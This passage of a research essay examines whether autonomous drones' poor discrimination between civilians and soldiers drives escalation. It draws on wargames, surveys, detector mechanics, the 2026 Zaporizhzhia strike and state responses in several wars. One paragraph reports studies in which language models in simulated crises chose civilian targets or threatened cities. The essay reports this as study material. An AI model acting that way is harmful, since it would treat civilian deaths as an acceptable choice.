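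Pauly's assurance dilemma applies to such a signal. Poor discrimination adds another problem, because the signal itself may kill civilians, and the enemy then has to work out whether those deaths were intended as part of the signal.

RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Lin-Greenberg's games offer a possible explanation. An enemy that expects a mild reaction to the destruction of a drone has less to fear from attacking one than from attacking a base full of soldiers, who can act as Schelling's trip wire. A mild reaction makes a crisis easier to contain, but expecting one could make the first attack more tempting. However, RAND found that others might not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment.

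In RAND's wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This agrees with Altmann and Sauer's warning about swarms, but RAND describes its work as exploratory, and one game can show that such escalation is possible but not how often it would happen. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. This matters for assurance even if a weapon identifies its targets well, because a drone searching for military trucks will not notice that the enemy has stopped shelling a town and is waiting for an answer.

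The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games in 2023 for *Algorithmic Stability* to test whether it matters how much a government knows about its rival's AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, had to defend an ally against another nuclear power. Some received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the others did not know what those capabilities were.

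In the opening round, players chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of players in each combined several kinds of pressure. The group that lacked information was more eager to talk to the rival through diplomats. Players in both groups wanted more surveillance, but some worried that the rival's automated warning systems might mistake it for preparation for an attack.

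CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", which goes well beyond the evidence. The games had so few players that the researchers could have missed a large difference, and they varied what players knew about a rival's AI rather than what the AI did. CSIS also finds that gaps in intelligence about enemy algorithms can make escalation more likely once fighting has started. That finding is more relevant to the five-link claim, in which the adversary has to judge an enemy's weapon from its effects during a war.

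The CSIS games also did not vary harm to civilians. In the third round, the rival had destroyed half of the ally's civilian infrastructure for water, energy and telecommunications, but both groups faced the same destruction. If one group's rival had hit only airfields and ports, the round would have tested whether attacks on civilian targets lead players to escalate.

### Games between language models

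Language models can play hundreds of games in the time that a human team needs for one, though their choices are better evidence about models than about governments. Models vary widely in their willingness to attack civilians. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises and found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all chose civilian targets. LLaMA did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set newer models against one another in 21 nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 directed its planned strikes away from population centres even when it escalated, Claude Sonnet 4 never started an all-out nuclear war, and Gemini 3 Flash threatened to launch at the enemy's cities. Payne's rules also occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.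 In one game GPT-5.2 chose strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. The opponent could see the destruction, with no evidence that GPT-5.2 had chosen a limited strike. The design of a game also affects the results. League and Dawson's AI players avoided war until one side had orders to settle a border dispute on its own terms, although League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Models also have an obvious weakness as substitutes for people, since Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o made much the same choices whether the instructions described the players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

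### What surveys ask, and whom

Surveys can reach hundreds or thousands of people, which solves the problem of small samples, but respondents spend only a few minutes on a short scenario and have nobody to argue with. An essay in War on the Rocks suggests that games are arguably more realistic, because players' decisions have consequences within the game. Lin-Greenberg sensibly combined the two methods, using games to see how players reasoned and a survey to check the pattern on a larger group.

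Much of the survey work on autonomous weapons is about whether people would accept their use. In experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans' opposition depended heavily on context. People became more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later tested several possible reasons for the public's dislike, including fear of accidents, the difficulty of assigning responsibility, and the idea that being killed by a machine is undignified. In an experiment on Americans published in 2024, they found that beliefs about how often the machines make mistakes, compared with human-operated weapons, clearly affected support.

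That suggests some domestic pressure for better discrimination, at least in democracies. It also fits the rival claim that accurate weapons lower the barrier to war, because a public that believes a weapon rarely makes mistakes will object less to its use. Accuracy affected ordinary Americans' judgment of whether to use a weapon, but in the Taiwan game it had no detectable effect on the orders that experts recommended in a crisis. This may be because the samples differed, or because the experts were thinking about sailors in danger. Both groups were judging weapons that their own side would use, not weapons that threatened them.

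Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that close to 60% of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million civilians in an Iranian city, if the alternative was a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers. In their scenario, Iran had started the war by attacking an American warship. This finding casts doubt on the hope that public morality would restrain a government once a war had begun. But the strike was meant to end the war and save soldiers, not to avenge American civilians, so the survey provides little evidence of how much the deaths of American civilians would add to the demand for revenge.

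Leys's scenarios treat a machine's malfunction as a possible excuse for not retaliating, which works only if people accept that nobody is to blame. In a survey experiment published in 2015, James Igoe Walsh found that people still held political and military leaders responsible for what autonomous weapons did, and also assigned some responsibility to the weapons' designers. If the public in a country under attack judges foreign leaders the same way, blaming the software will not excuse those leaders. Respondents might judge enemy leaders differently, but probably less forgivingly.

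Payne reports that, in another set of experiments, Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz found in 2025 that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. This supports Schelling's argument about leaving something to chance, but it does not address assurance. A useful follow-up would test whether the enemy expects the automated system to leave it alone if it gives way.

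Testing the third link requires an experiment that puts respondents in the country under attack. All of them would read that a rival's drone had killed twelve people at a market in their own country. A third would read that a commander had ordered the strike, a third that an operator had misread the video, and a third that the software had picked the wrong target. They would then say whether their government should respond, and whether it should attack soldiers or towns. None of these surveys made that comparison. The experiment would not be especially expensive, because about 390 people in each group, or some 1,200 in all, would give researchers a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points.

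Asking respondents whether they expected the killing to continue if their country held back would separate anger from calculation. If people were less angry about the software's mistake than about the commander's order, but expected more deaths to follow from the mistake, the rival government could do as much harm as good by explaining that software was to blame. If they reacted to all three causes in the same way, Schelling's doubt that intent matters much would extend to software. Officials might answer differently from the public, but researchers could give the same three versions to teams of officers in a comparative wargame.

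## Battlefield evidence: how well autonomous drones tell civilians from soldiers

Survey researchers can stipulate that software picked the wrong target, but investigators of real strikes in cities have to work that out from wreckage, and they have managed it for very few strikes. The first step of the claim, that these weapons cannot spare civilians, therefore still has to be judged mostly from how the software works.

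### How a drone finds a target

A drone that selects its own target needs a camera, a small computer and a program called an object detector. Engineers build the detector by training a neural network on thousands of images in which people have marked and labelled the objects of interest. The network learns the patterns that go with each label without anyone writing them as rules. In flight, the detector processes each frame of video and outputs a box around each object it has a label for, with a score between 0 and 1, such as "military truck, 0.83".

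The drone attacks if the score passes a threshold that engineers chose beforehand. With a low threshold it will attack some tractors, and with a high one it will fly past some real army trucks. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while better training can reduce both. The score also can't be read as a probability, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Of 100 objects that score 0.83, far fewer than 83 may be army trucks. A detector can choose only from the labels its engineers gave it, so it may label an unfamiliar model of refuse lorry an army truck and give it a high score.

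Most of these drones are one-way weapons. If nothing passes the threshold before a drone's battery runs down, it will either ditch in a field or dive at the best candidate it has found, depending on what its programmers chose in advance.

The danger a detector poses to civilians depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose a hypothetical detector correctly labels 90% of army trucks and mislabels 2% of civilian trucks as army trucks, and a drone strikes every truck it flags. On a stretch of front with 50 army trucks and 10 civilian ones, it flags an average of 45 army trucks and 0.2 civilian trucks, so fewer than one strike in 200 hits a civilian truck. In a city with 10 army trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, it flags an average of 9 army trucks and 20 civilian ones, so more than two-thirds of the strikes hit civilian trucks.

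Suppose the engineers then raise the threshold until the detector flags only 0.1% of civilian trucks, which lowers the share of army trucks it flags to 50%. In the city it now flags five army trucks and one civilian truck. That is much better, but one strike in six still hits a civilian truck.

Terminal guidance is easier, because the software only has to keep the patch of the image chosen by the operator in the centre of the frame. The software may still switch from a truck to a similar shape beside it when smoke drifts across, and once the link is lost, the operator cannot abort the attack if somebody walks up to the truck.

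Outsiders can struggle to tell terminal guidance from skilled flying. ZALA, which makes Russia's Lancet attack drone, has credited terminal guidance with hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian specialists thought the final approach in the footage looked like a person steering. But one Lancet operator described an aid called "Ira", which he can switch on at the end and which "takes over and does the job". CSIS traces the name to software that ZALA uses on civilian drones to look for fires, floods and faults in energy infrastructure.

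### What the software recognises

Detection software classifies objects by their appearance. In 2025 the news site WhoWhatWhy described Ukrainian software that could tell trucks, decoys and tanks apart, a useful and difficult task. But "civilian" is a legal status that depends on what a person does and whom they fight for. Both armies in Ukraine drive ordinary pickups and vans near the front, so even software that identified every van correctly would not show whether the people inside were civilians.

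Soldiers can also gain legal protection within seconds, by surrendering or by being wounded too badly to fight, although their uniforms and outlines stay the same. Engineers could train a detector on raised hands, but people also surrender by dropping a rifle, waving a shirt or lying still, and a wounded man may not move at all. Soldiers in Ukraine have managed to surrender to piloted drones because someone watching the video understood. They could not surrender to a drone programmed to dive at human shapes, so they would have little reason to stop fighting, much as a government has little reason to hold back if it gains nothing by doing so.

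Software that correctly identifies a military target can still miss civilians nearby. Suppose it detects an army truck parked outside a bakery. The law requires the attacker to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military gain, but software that detects only trucks can't detect the people queuing on the pavement. If it could also detect people, it could count those in the queue, but not the bakers inside.

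Detectors are also easy to fool. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a system to spot approaching US Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

Failures like these spare people, but over a long war they may shift the danger towards civilians. Soldiers have good reason to learn what the software responds to and change their appearance, while a family in a van doesn't know what it responds to. Armies therefore have to keep retraining their detectors. CSIS describes a Russian system, Mushtra-E, that automates this by collecting new imagery from the user's own drones, retraining the network and reloading it. Imagery from the front should help a detector keep up with new camouflage, but it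 probably does little to improve its performance in a city street.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The fullest account of the 6 July 2026 strike is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which Meduza summarised. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian model that resembles a toy aeroplane. According to Meduza, it flew in a group of about six. As it approached the petrol station, it hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

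The evidence that the drone was autonomous is mainly its hardware. The Molniyas that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. Inside, investigators found a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and that students and start-ups use for robotics. It was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its contents. It held images of the terrain, which let the drone follow landmarks along its programmed course, and code showing which kinds of object, such as propane tanks, its developers had trained it to attack. Nvidia confirmed what the modules were from photographs that reporters took of two unexploded drones.

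On this evidence, people chose the petrol station and the kind of object to hit, and the software chose the specific object. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the developers had trained the software in virtual reality. Simulation is a cheap way to produce training images, but detectors often do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising it, although the photographs and Nvidia's confirmation do not depend on their word. As Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, so readers have to infer its contents from the two that reporters saw. Kramer calls propane tanks only the "most likely" target. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in the city since May. Local air defence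 officials say Russia has aimed them at petrol stations and military recruitment centres, but why it chose those targets is unclear.

This case is weaker evidence about discrimination than it first appears, because the deaths happened when the drone failed to get round a building. As far as anyone can tell, the software did not label a person as a soldier or a civilian object as a military one. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have flown into propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, and might have killed more people. Unless the Russians had some reason to think that the station was supplying the Ukrainian army, the fault lies mainly with whoever sent an experimental weapon there. Autonomy did remove one safeguard, since a pilot watching live video might have noticed a young woman running and turned away, though the conduct of some Russian pilots elsewhere gives reason to doubt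 it.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut, and the V2U

The first killings by fully autonomous drones probably took place in 2024, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which relies on a New Scientist report, describes a one-off Ukrainian test in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area (quoted in Castellanos-Jankiewicz, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026). The public account comes largely from the manufacturer, and Small Wars Journal qualifies it with "if true".

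The test provides no evidence of whether the drones can tell civilians from soldiers, because their software only had to find something to hit. The Ukrainians relied on the location to ensure that the target was Russian. This can work when no civilians are in the area, as with a marked minefield, but it fails if a civilian returns, for example to check on a house. Ukraine has since tested systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, where many civilians live. Meduza had seen no reports of deaths from those tests by late August 2026.

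Russia's V2U drone may have a longer record. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025. Ukrainian analysts found that V2Us lack the parts an operator would need to control them, but carry enough computing power to recognise targets. The drones also fly in groups and appear to coordinate using visual markings. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon and is still developing it "despite resulting civilian casualties".

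That seems to conflict with what Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS fellow, told Kramer: that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of AI killing civilians. Both can be true if the earlier casualties were all injuries, or if investigators could not link a particular death to the software. Either way, such drones had probably harmed other civilians before the three people in Zaporizhzhia.

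### Who or what chose the target

At least 372 civilians died in Ukraine in October 2026 and 1,981 were injured, up from 183 and 1,021 in October 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). The mission had already counted 2,570 deaths between January and September, according to The Insider's *2026 is already the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians* (2026), which brings the ten-month total to about 2,940, more than in all of 2025. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) puts the death toll since February 2022 at almost 18,000.

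These figures cover every weapon, including shells and aerial bombs. EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026) gives part of the UN's breakdown by weapon for September. The UN does not categorize casualties by whether software picked the target.

| Weapon | Who or what usually picks the target | Known civilian toll in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | A pilot watching live video, sometimes with software for the final approach | 562 killed or injured in September 2026 |
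| Long-range missiles and drones | Planners, who enter coordinates before launch | 165 killed and 1,119 injured in September 2026 |
| Drones that select their own targets | Software, within a place that people chose | Three documented deaths, all on 6 July 2026 |

Shells, aerial bombs, mines and everything else account for the remaining 587 casualties in September, about a quarter of the total.

Most pilots of short-range drones can see what they are about to hit. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity in Kherson province, where drone pilots pursued people on foot, in cars and in ambulances. Better recognition would not have saved those victims, because the pilots already knew they were civilians. *Ukranian Drones*, a press feature from before the July strike, reports that drones under full human control are far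 more common than semiautonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds. The Ukrainian army also still relies on people to decide whether to attack, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

The basic version of the Shahed, a long-range Iranian drone that Russia builds in large numbers, has no camera. It flies to a set point and explodes there, whether it hits a transformer station or a block of flats. Jamming can push it off course, and air defences can bring it down on a street. People chose these targets too, but nobody was watching when the drone arrived. The UN figure combines long-range drones with missiles, so it does not show how many people the drones alone killed.

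The line between drones that fly to set coordinates and drones that look for targets is getting less clear. Frontliner dates the first confirmed Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio link to June 2025, and reports that in 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, which finds and strikes targets by itself. If such drones become common, investigators could no longer assume that a long-range drone hit the target a planner chose.

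In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023, and both have used drones in towns. In September 2025 a drone hit a mosque in El Fasher during dawn prayers and killed about 70 people. Most drones in the war are remotely piloted aircraft or one-way weapons that fly to coordinates, and there is no public evidence that software chose the mosque.

The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia are about one in a thousand of the civilian deaths the UN verified in Ukraine in the first ten months of 2026. The real share is probably higher, because a drone that explodes destroys much of the evidence about what guided it, and the best-preserved computers come from drones that failed to explode. Even if investigators have missed 29 deaths for every one they have documented, autonomous selection would account for 90 deaths, or 3% of the total. Almost all the civilian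 deaths in Ukraine have resulted from people's choices, whether they aimed at civilians, accepted that civilians would die or used weapons too inaccurate for the place.

Much of that toll therefore lies outside the first link, because the users could have spared the victims.

### The dispute over the legal standard

The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons mainly because their effects are hard to foresee and limit. It wants governments to ban those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. It would restrict the others, for example to attacking only things that are military by nature, in a limited area, for a limited time and away from civilians. The Zaporizhzhia strike would have broken at least two of those restrictions, and the Bakhmut test would have fallen under the ban on targeting people.

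Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that autonomous drones also make it harder to hold anyone accountable for a killing. The laws of war require attackers to verify their targets, but if jamming has cut off a drone behind enemy lines, nobody can check what its camera recorded, even afterwards. Criminal liability depends on who intended a particular attack, and in Zaporizhzhia, he writes, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He thinks courts would be unlikely to convict a commander whose weapon killed somebody in a way the commander could not foresee.

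Others answer that commanders remain responsible for what they launch, including for the precautions they failed to take. The Zaporizhzhia case fits this answer rather well, because if the station was a civilian site, the people who programmed the drone to attack it broke the law before the software did anything. The accountability gap that worries Castellanos-Jankiewicz is wider when a commander sends a drone after army trucks in good faith and it hits a school bus, but nobody has yet documented such a case.

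Wood, who favours autonomous weapons, replied in 2026 that critics define the weapons too broadly and judge them by the wrong test. His complaint about definitions has some merit. The ICRC's definition covers land mines as well as drones that hunt for people, and a claim that is true of both is unlikely to be informative about either.

Armies may lawfully fire artillery shells, which cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. The legality of an attack depends mostly on whether the people who launched the weapon could direct it at a military target in that place and whether they took care to limit the harm. By that standard, the hypothetical truck detector might be lawful at the front, where fewer than one strike in 200 went wrong, but would be very hard to defend in the city.

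But a commander can apply that standard only by knowing roughly how often the weapon errs in the place where it will fly, and the ICRC's objection is strongest on this point. A gunner can look up how far shells typically scatter, but a detector's error rate changes with the season, the light, the traffic and the enemy's camouflage, and each retraining produces software that nobody has tested in quite the same form. Developers could measure error rates in realistic conditions before each release. Without such tests, a commander can only guess whether the risk was acceptable.

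### Whether software could spare civilians

Kramer reports that some experts think weapons should eventually be required to carry AI. A weapon with a camera and a detector could turn away from a bus, which an unguided bomb cannot do. He also notes that an autonomous drone can be more accurate than a munition that flies to coordinates. Wohlstetter had the same hope for cruise missiles, except that here the improvement would be in choosing the target as well as in hitting it.

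The closest thing to a measurement is a set of Ukrainian estimates from 2025, which put the hit rate of piloted attack drones at 10 to 20%, and that of drones with terminal guidance (software for the final approach) at 70 to 80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 6.7 launches to hit one target without the software and 1.3 with it. If each launch carried the same risk to civilians, the software would cut civilian deaths per target hit by four-fifths. Guided launches would have to be more than five times as dangerous as unguided ones to kill more civilians per target hit.

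That calculation is too favorable to the software for two reasons. The estimates count hits on targets that people had chosen, so they don't measure how well software chooses targets. And an army that needs fewer drones per target may launch just as many and attack more targets, in which case the relevant measure is the danger per launch.

The benefit also depends on which weapon the autonomous one replaces. Software that attacks only tanks would probably kill fewer civilians than the shells an army would otherwise fire into a village, but it might kill more than a careful pilot with a clear picture and time to look. Replacing the drone pilots who hunted people in Kherson could save many lives if the new software had no target category for people, but an army that wanted to hunt people would presumably add one.

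Nobody has published a comparison of civilian deaths from autonomous and piloted drones in similar places. Battlefield records would be lopsided anyway, because a drone that flies past a civilian van leaves no wreckage or victims to count. An army could fill this gap by flying drones without warheads over ordinary traffic, recording what their detectors flagged and passed over, and letting outsiders check the results. These tests would also give an adversary better evidence about the weapon than its strikes do. An army whose software flagged buses as targets would be less likely to welcome such tests.

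## Battlefield evidence: how governments respond when drones hit civilians

When drones hit a town, the country's government often says within hours whether it thinks the attack was deliberate, and then chooses a response. Three wars of the 2020s therefore offer evidence about the later steps in the argument: what an adversary believes about the weapon, how it interprets the deaths, and whether it then drops its restraint. People chose the targets in nearly all of these attacks, so the evidence applies more to drones and missiles in general than to autonomous ones.

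In a clear case supporting the claim, a government would first spare targets it could hit, then come to believe that the enemy's weapons would kill its own civilians whatever it did, and then attack those targets. It would also have had no earlier plan to attack them, because the deaths could then have served as a pretext.

### Russia and Ukraine: cities and power plants

On 8 October 2022 an explosion damaged the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. Two days later Russia fired more than 80 missiles and about two dozen drones at Ukrainian cities and power stations, and Vladimir Putin called this an answer to terrorism. Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russian units had received orders to prepare the strikes on 2 and 3 October, before the explosion. It had an interest in saying so, but an attack of that size takes time to plan. Russia was also losing ground at the front and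 had just appointed a new commander.

Ukraine's government has consistently described the attacks on its cities and power grid as deliberate terror. It has not blamed the drones' inaccuracy, although the basic Shahed has no camera. In 2022, Ukraine held back from striking deep inside Russia partly because it had few weapons with enough range and its allies forbade it to use theirs there, so it had little restraint to abandon. Iran was similarly limited before Libya sent it missiles in 1985.

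By early 2024 Ukraine had enough long-range drones of its own to attack Russian oil refineries regularly. The refineries supply fuel to the army and earn money for the state, so Ukraine would have had good reasons to hit them even if Russia had never attacked a Ukrainian power station. Russia responded that spring with some of its most destructive attacks on Ukrainian power plants. On 11 April 2024, the day missiles destroyed the Trypilska plant near Kyiv, Putin told the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, that Russia had avoided such strikes during the winter for humanitarian reasons, to avoid cutting off hospitals, but that Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy sites had then forced it to respond.

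Putin blamed enemy drones for ending Russia's claimed restraint, but his complaint was that they had hit the refineries they were aimed at, so better discrimination would not have addressed it. It is also doubtful that Russia was showing restraint, because it had bombed the grid throughout the previous winter and had not stopped entirely in this one. In the same conversation, Putin linked Russia's strikes to weakening Ukraine's arms industry, which was a sufficient reason for them.

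Ukraine later made its own threat. In September 2025 Volodymyr Zelensky warned that if Russia tried to black out Kyiv, there would be a blackout in Moscow. That autumn, Ukrainian strikes did cut the power in Belgorod, a Russian city near the border. Zelensky's threat makes sense only if he saw the attacks on the grid as a policy that Moscow could change, and he wanted to give it a reason to do so.

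### Two accusations against Ukrainian drones

Russia also accuses Ukraine of killing civilians on purpose. On New Year's Eve 2025, drones hit a café and hotel in Khorly, a village in the occupied part of Kherson province, and killed more than twenty people, according to the Russian-installed authorities. They said the attackers must have known who was inside because a reconnaissance drone had flown over beforehand. Ukraine's military replied that it attacks only military targets. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities most nights, and its later attacks look much like the earlier ones, so it is hard to say what the deaths changed.

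The other accusation involved no deaths, yet Russia tied a more dramatic response to it. On 29 December 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Ukraine had sent 91 drones against one of Putin's residences, and that Russia had already chosen targets for retaliation and would revise its position in peace talks. Zelensky called the story a fabrication, and American newspapers reported that the CIA had found no attempt to hit the residence. On the night of 8 January Russia fired an Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at western Ukraine. Its defence ministry described the strike as the response to the alleged attack.

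If the American assessment was right, Russia's leaders either believed something false or wanted an excuse. An excuse seems more likely, because Moscow was resisting American pressure for a settlement at the time. The episode also shows why a government's statement that it acted in response to enemy drones is weak evidence that the drones caused the action.

### Attempts to agree limits on energy targets

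Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly discussed sparing each other's energy sites, which is the kind of limited bargain that Schelling had in mind.

| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Qatar was reportedly preparing talks on a mutual halt to energy strikes | The talks collapsed when Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk province |
| March 2025 | A 30-day halt, after a call between Trump and Putin | Each side accused the other of breaking it, and the Kremlin let it expire |
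| January 2026 | A short pause in strikes on Kyiv during extreme cold | Russia resumed large attacks in early February |
| September 2026 | A mutual pledge, which Trump proposed | The Kremlin praised the idea but did not commit itself |
| October 2026 | An "energy ceasefire" that Trump said would start at once | Ukraine reported strikes on energy sites the same day |

The most recent attempts were more about fuel than civilians. RFE/RL's *Trump Says Russia, Ukraine Agree To Halt Strikes On Energy Targets* reports that Trump announced the agreement in September, one day after criticising Ukraine for hitting Russian refineries. Meduza's *Kremlin calls energy truce ‘a very good idea’* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, welcomed the truce in those words but said it would not by itself save world markets from shortages. On 9 October Trump announced that Russia would supply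 diesel to the United States, and the ceasefire followed two days later. Peskov denied any direct link between the two.

Trump announced the energy ceasefire in a short social media post that gave no details and ended "Do not break it!", according to AsiaOne's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'* (2026). ABC News' *Russia strikes power plant in Ukraine after Trump announces energy ceasefire* (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, Russia struck a thermal power plant at least twice that day. Zelensky supported the truce but reserved the right to retaliate if Russia ignored it. Xinhua's *Russia says contacts continue on possible Ukraine energy truce, no progress yet* (2026) quotes Peskov as wanting a lasting peace rather than a temporary truce.

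Each side blamed the other's conduct. On 15 October Peskov said Ukraine had never observed a moratorium, according to RT's *Песков* (2026), a report by Russian state media. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin had refused the energy truce to put maximum pressure on Ukraine before winter, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause* (2026). The timing fits, since Russia's ability to strike power stations gives it the most leverage in the cold months, when Ukrainians need them most. The Kremlin was still refusing on 21 October, according to the Ukrainian journalist Журавльов (2026) in *У Кремлі перед переговорами Путіна з Віткоффом повторили*.

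The talks are evidence against the strongest form of the claim. After four years of drones hitting apartment blocks, Ukraine was still willing to show restraint if Russia did the same. Neither government argued that a deal was pointless because the other side could not make its drones comply.

They might have had to face that problem if the truce had begun. Russia's defence ministry said it intercepted 604 Ukrainian drones in the night before 13 October. If Ukraine had told all its crews to avoid energy sites, and one drone in a hundred had hit such a site anyway because of jamming, falling debris or mistaken recognition, Russia would have counted about six violations by morning. According to Xinhua, Russia's own targets that night included a locomotive depot and an alleged missile workshop in Kyiv, a city full of substations and heating plants. A truce in a drone war needs either accurate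 weapons or an agreed allowance for accidents, and the public proposals did not include such an allowance.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was probably the first in which two nuclear powers attacked each other with large numbers of drones. It began after gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India blamed groups backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement.

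On 7 May India fired missiles at nine places that it called terrorist camps. It described the strikes as measured and non-escalatory and said that it had hit no Pakistani military sites. Some of the buildings were mosques, and Pakistan said that the strikes and cross-border shelling had killed 31 civilians. Pakistan's government accused India of deliberately targeting civilians and authorised its armed forces to avenge the deaths at a time and place of their choosing. India had avoided military sites partly to prevent escalation, but as a result most of the Pakistani dead were civilians.

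Loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before diving at a target, came next. On 8 May Pakistan said it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harops over several cities, and that one had killed a civilian in Sindh province and another had wounded four soldiers near Lahore. India said it had aimed at air-defence radars in response to an attempted Pakistani attack on its bases. A Harop can home in on radar signals or let an operator choose the target from its video, and public evidence does not show which method India used. A radar is about the easiest target for a machine to tell apart from civilian objects, because almost nothing else emits the same signal. But the drones had to fly over cities to reach the radars, and Pakistani guns shot some down there.

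Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that further retaliation was increasingly certain. The next night, according to India, Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places, apparently to test Indian air defences and gather intelligence. Pakistan denied this. India responded by sending armed drones against four Pakistani air-defence sites. A drone also set fire to a house in the Indian city of Ferozepur and injured a family. India accused Pakistan of letting civilian airliners keep flying and using them as cover for its attacks.

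On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi. Pakistan attacked Indian bases and, it said, facilities that India had used against Pakistani citizens. By late afternoon the two governments had agreed to stop fighting, after calls from American officials and a conversation between the two armies' directors of operations. Within hours people in Srinagar saw drones and heard explosions. Each government accused the other of breaking the agreement, but by morning both were observing it.

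Pakistan later reported 40 civilian deaths, and India about 21. Shells and missiles caused most of them. Each government accused the other of hitting civilians deliberately and replied that its own targets were military. Neither announced a campaign against the other's cities, although both could have mounted one.

The conflict escalated daily, from strikes on camps to strikes on radars and then air bases, but other causes explain this better than civilian deaths do. India had lost fighter jets on the first night, as it later admitted, and drones let it continue without risking more pilots. Pakistan needed to show that it could answer a strike on its territory. The drones seem to have made it easier to take the next step and easier to overlook an incident after the ceasefire, much as Leys predicted for unmanned weapons. Nuclear weapons were the strongest reason to stop, and would have been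 regardless of how well a Harop could distinguish civilians from military targets.

### Iran and the Gulf states

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded the same day with missiles and drones, many of them aimed at Arab countries that host American forces. By 10 May the United Arab Emirates had intercepted 2,265 drones, 551 ballistic missiles and 29 cruise missiles. Iran said it was attacking American bases and interests, and that any country that let its territory be used against Iran was a legitimate target. The Gulf governments reported hits on airports, hotels, homes, ports and refineries. One drone attack injured 32 civilians in the Bahraini town of Sitra. In Kuwait, a child died after debris from a drone fell on a residential area.

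These drones mostly flew to coordinates that planners had chosen, and some of the damage came from interceptions. A hotel near an American office might have been hit deliberately, by a drone that missed its target, or by falling wreckage, and the Gulf governments had little reason to care which. They held that Iran was attacking countries that were not at war with it. Their efforts to calm the crisis before the war had not protected them.

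The Gulf states' response comes closer to matching the five-link claim than anything that happened between India and Pakistan. For about two weeks they mostly condemned Iran, defended themselves and stayed out of the fighting. They then began urging Washington to keep fighting until it had seriously weakened Iran's military. Saudi Arabia went further and secretly bombed drone and missile launch sites in Iran and Iranian-backed militias in Iraq.

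Saudi Arabia showed restraint by staying out of the war until it found that neutrality gave it little protection. But Iran had chosen to attack Saudi oil facilities and the areas around American bases, so even if its drones had been perfectly accurate, Saudi leaders would have had almost the same reason to conclude that neutrality was not working. They also had a purely military motive. Analysts estimated that by late March the Emirates and Kuwait had used about 75% of their Patriot interceptors, and Bahrain up to 87%. A country running out of interceptors has to find another way to stop drones, and the obvious one is to destroy the launchers. Keeping the raids secret also fits that motive better than revenge, because governments usually want revenge to be seen.

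Saudi Arabia did not, as far as anyone has reported, attack Iranian towns. It gave up one restraint and kept the other.

### The school in Minab
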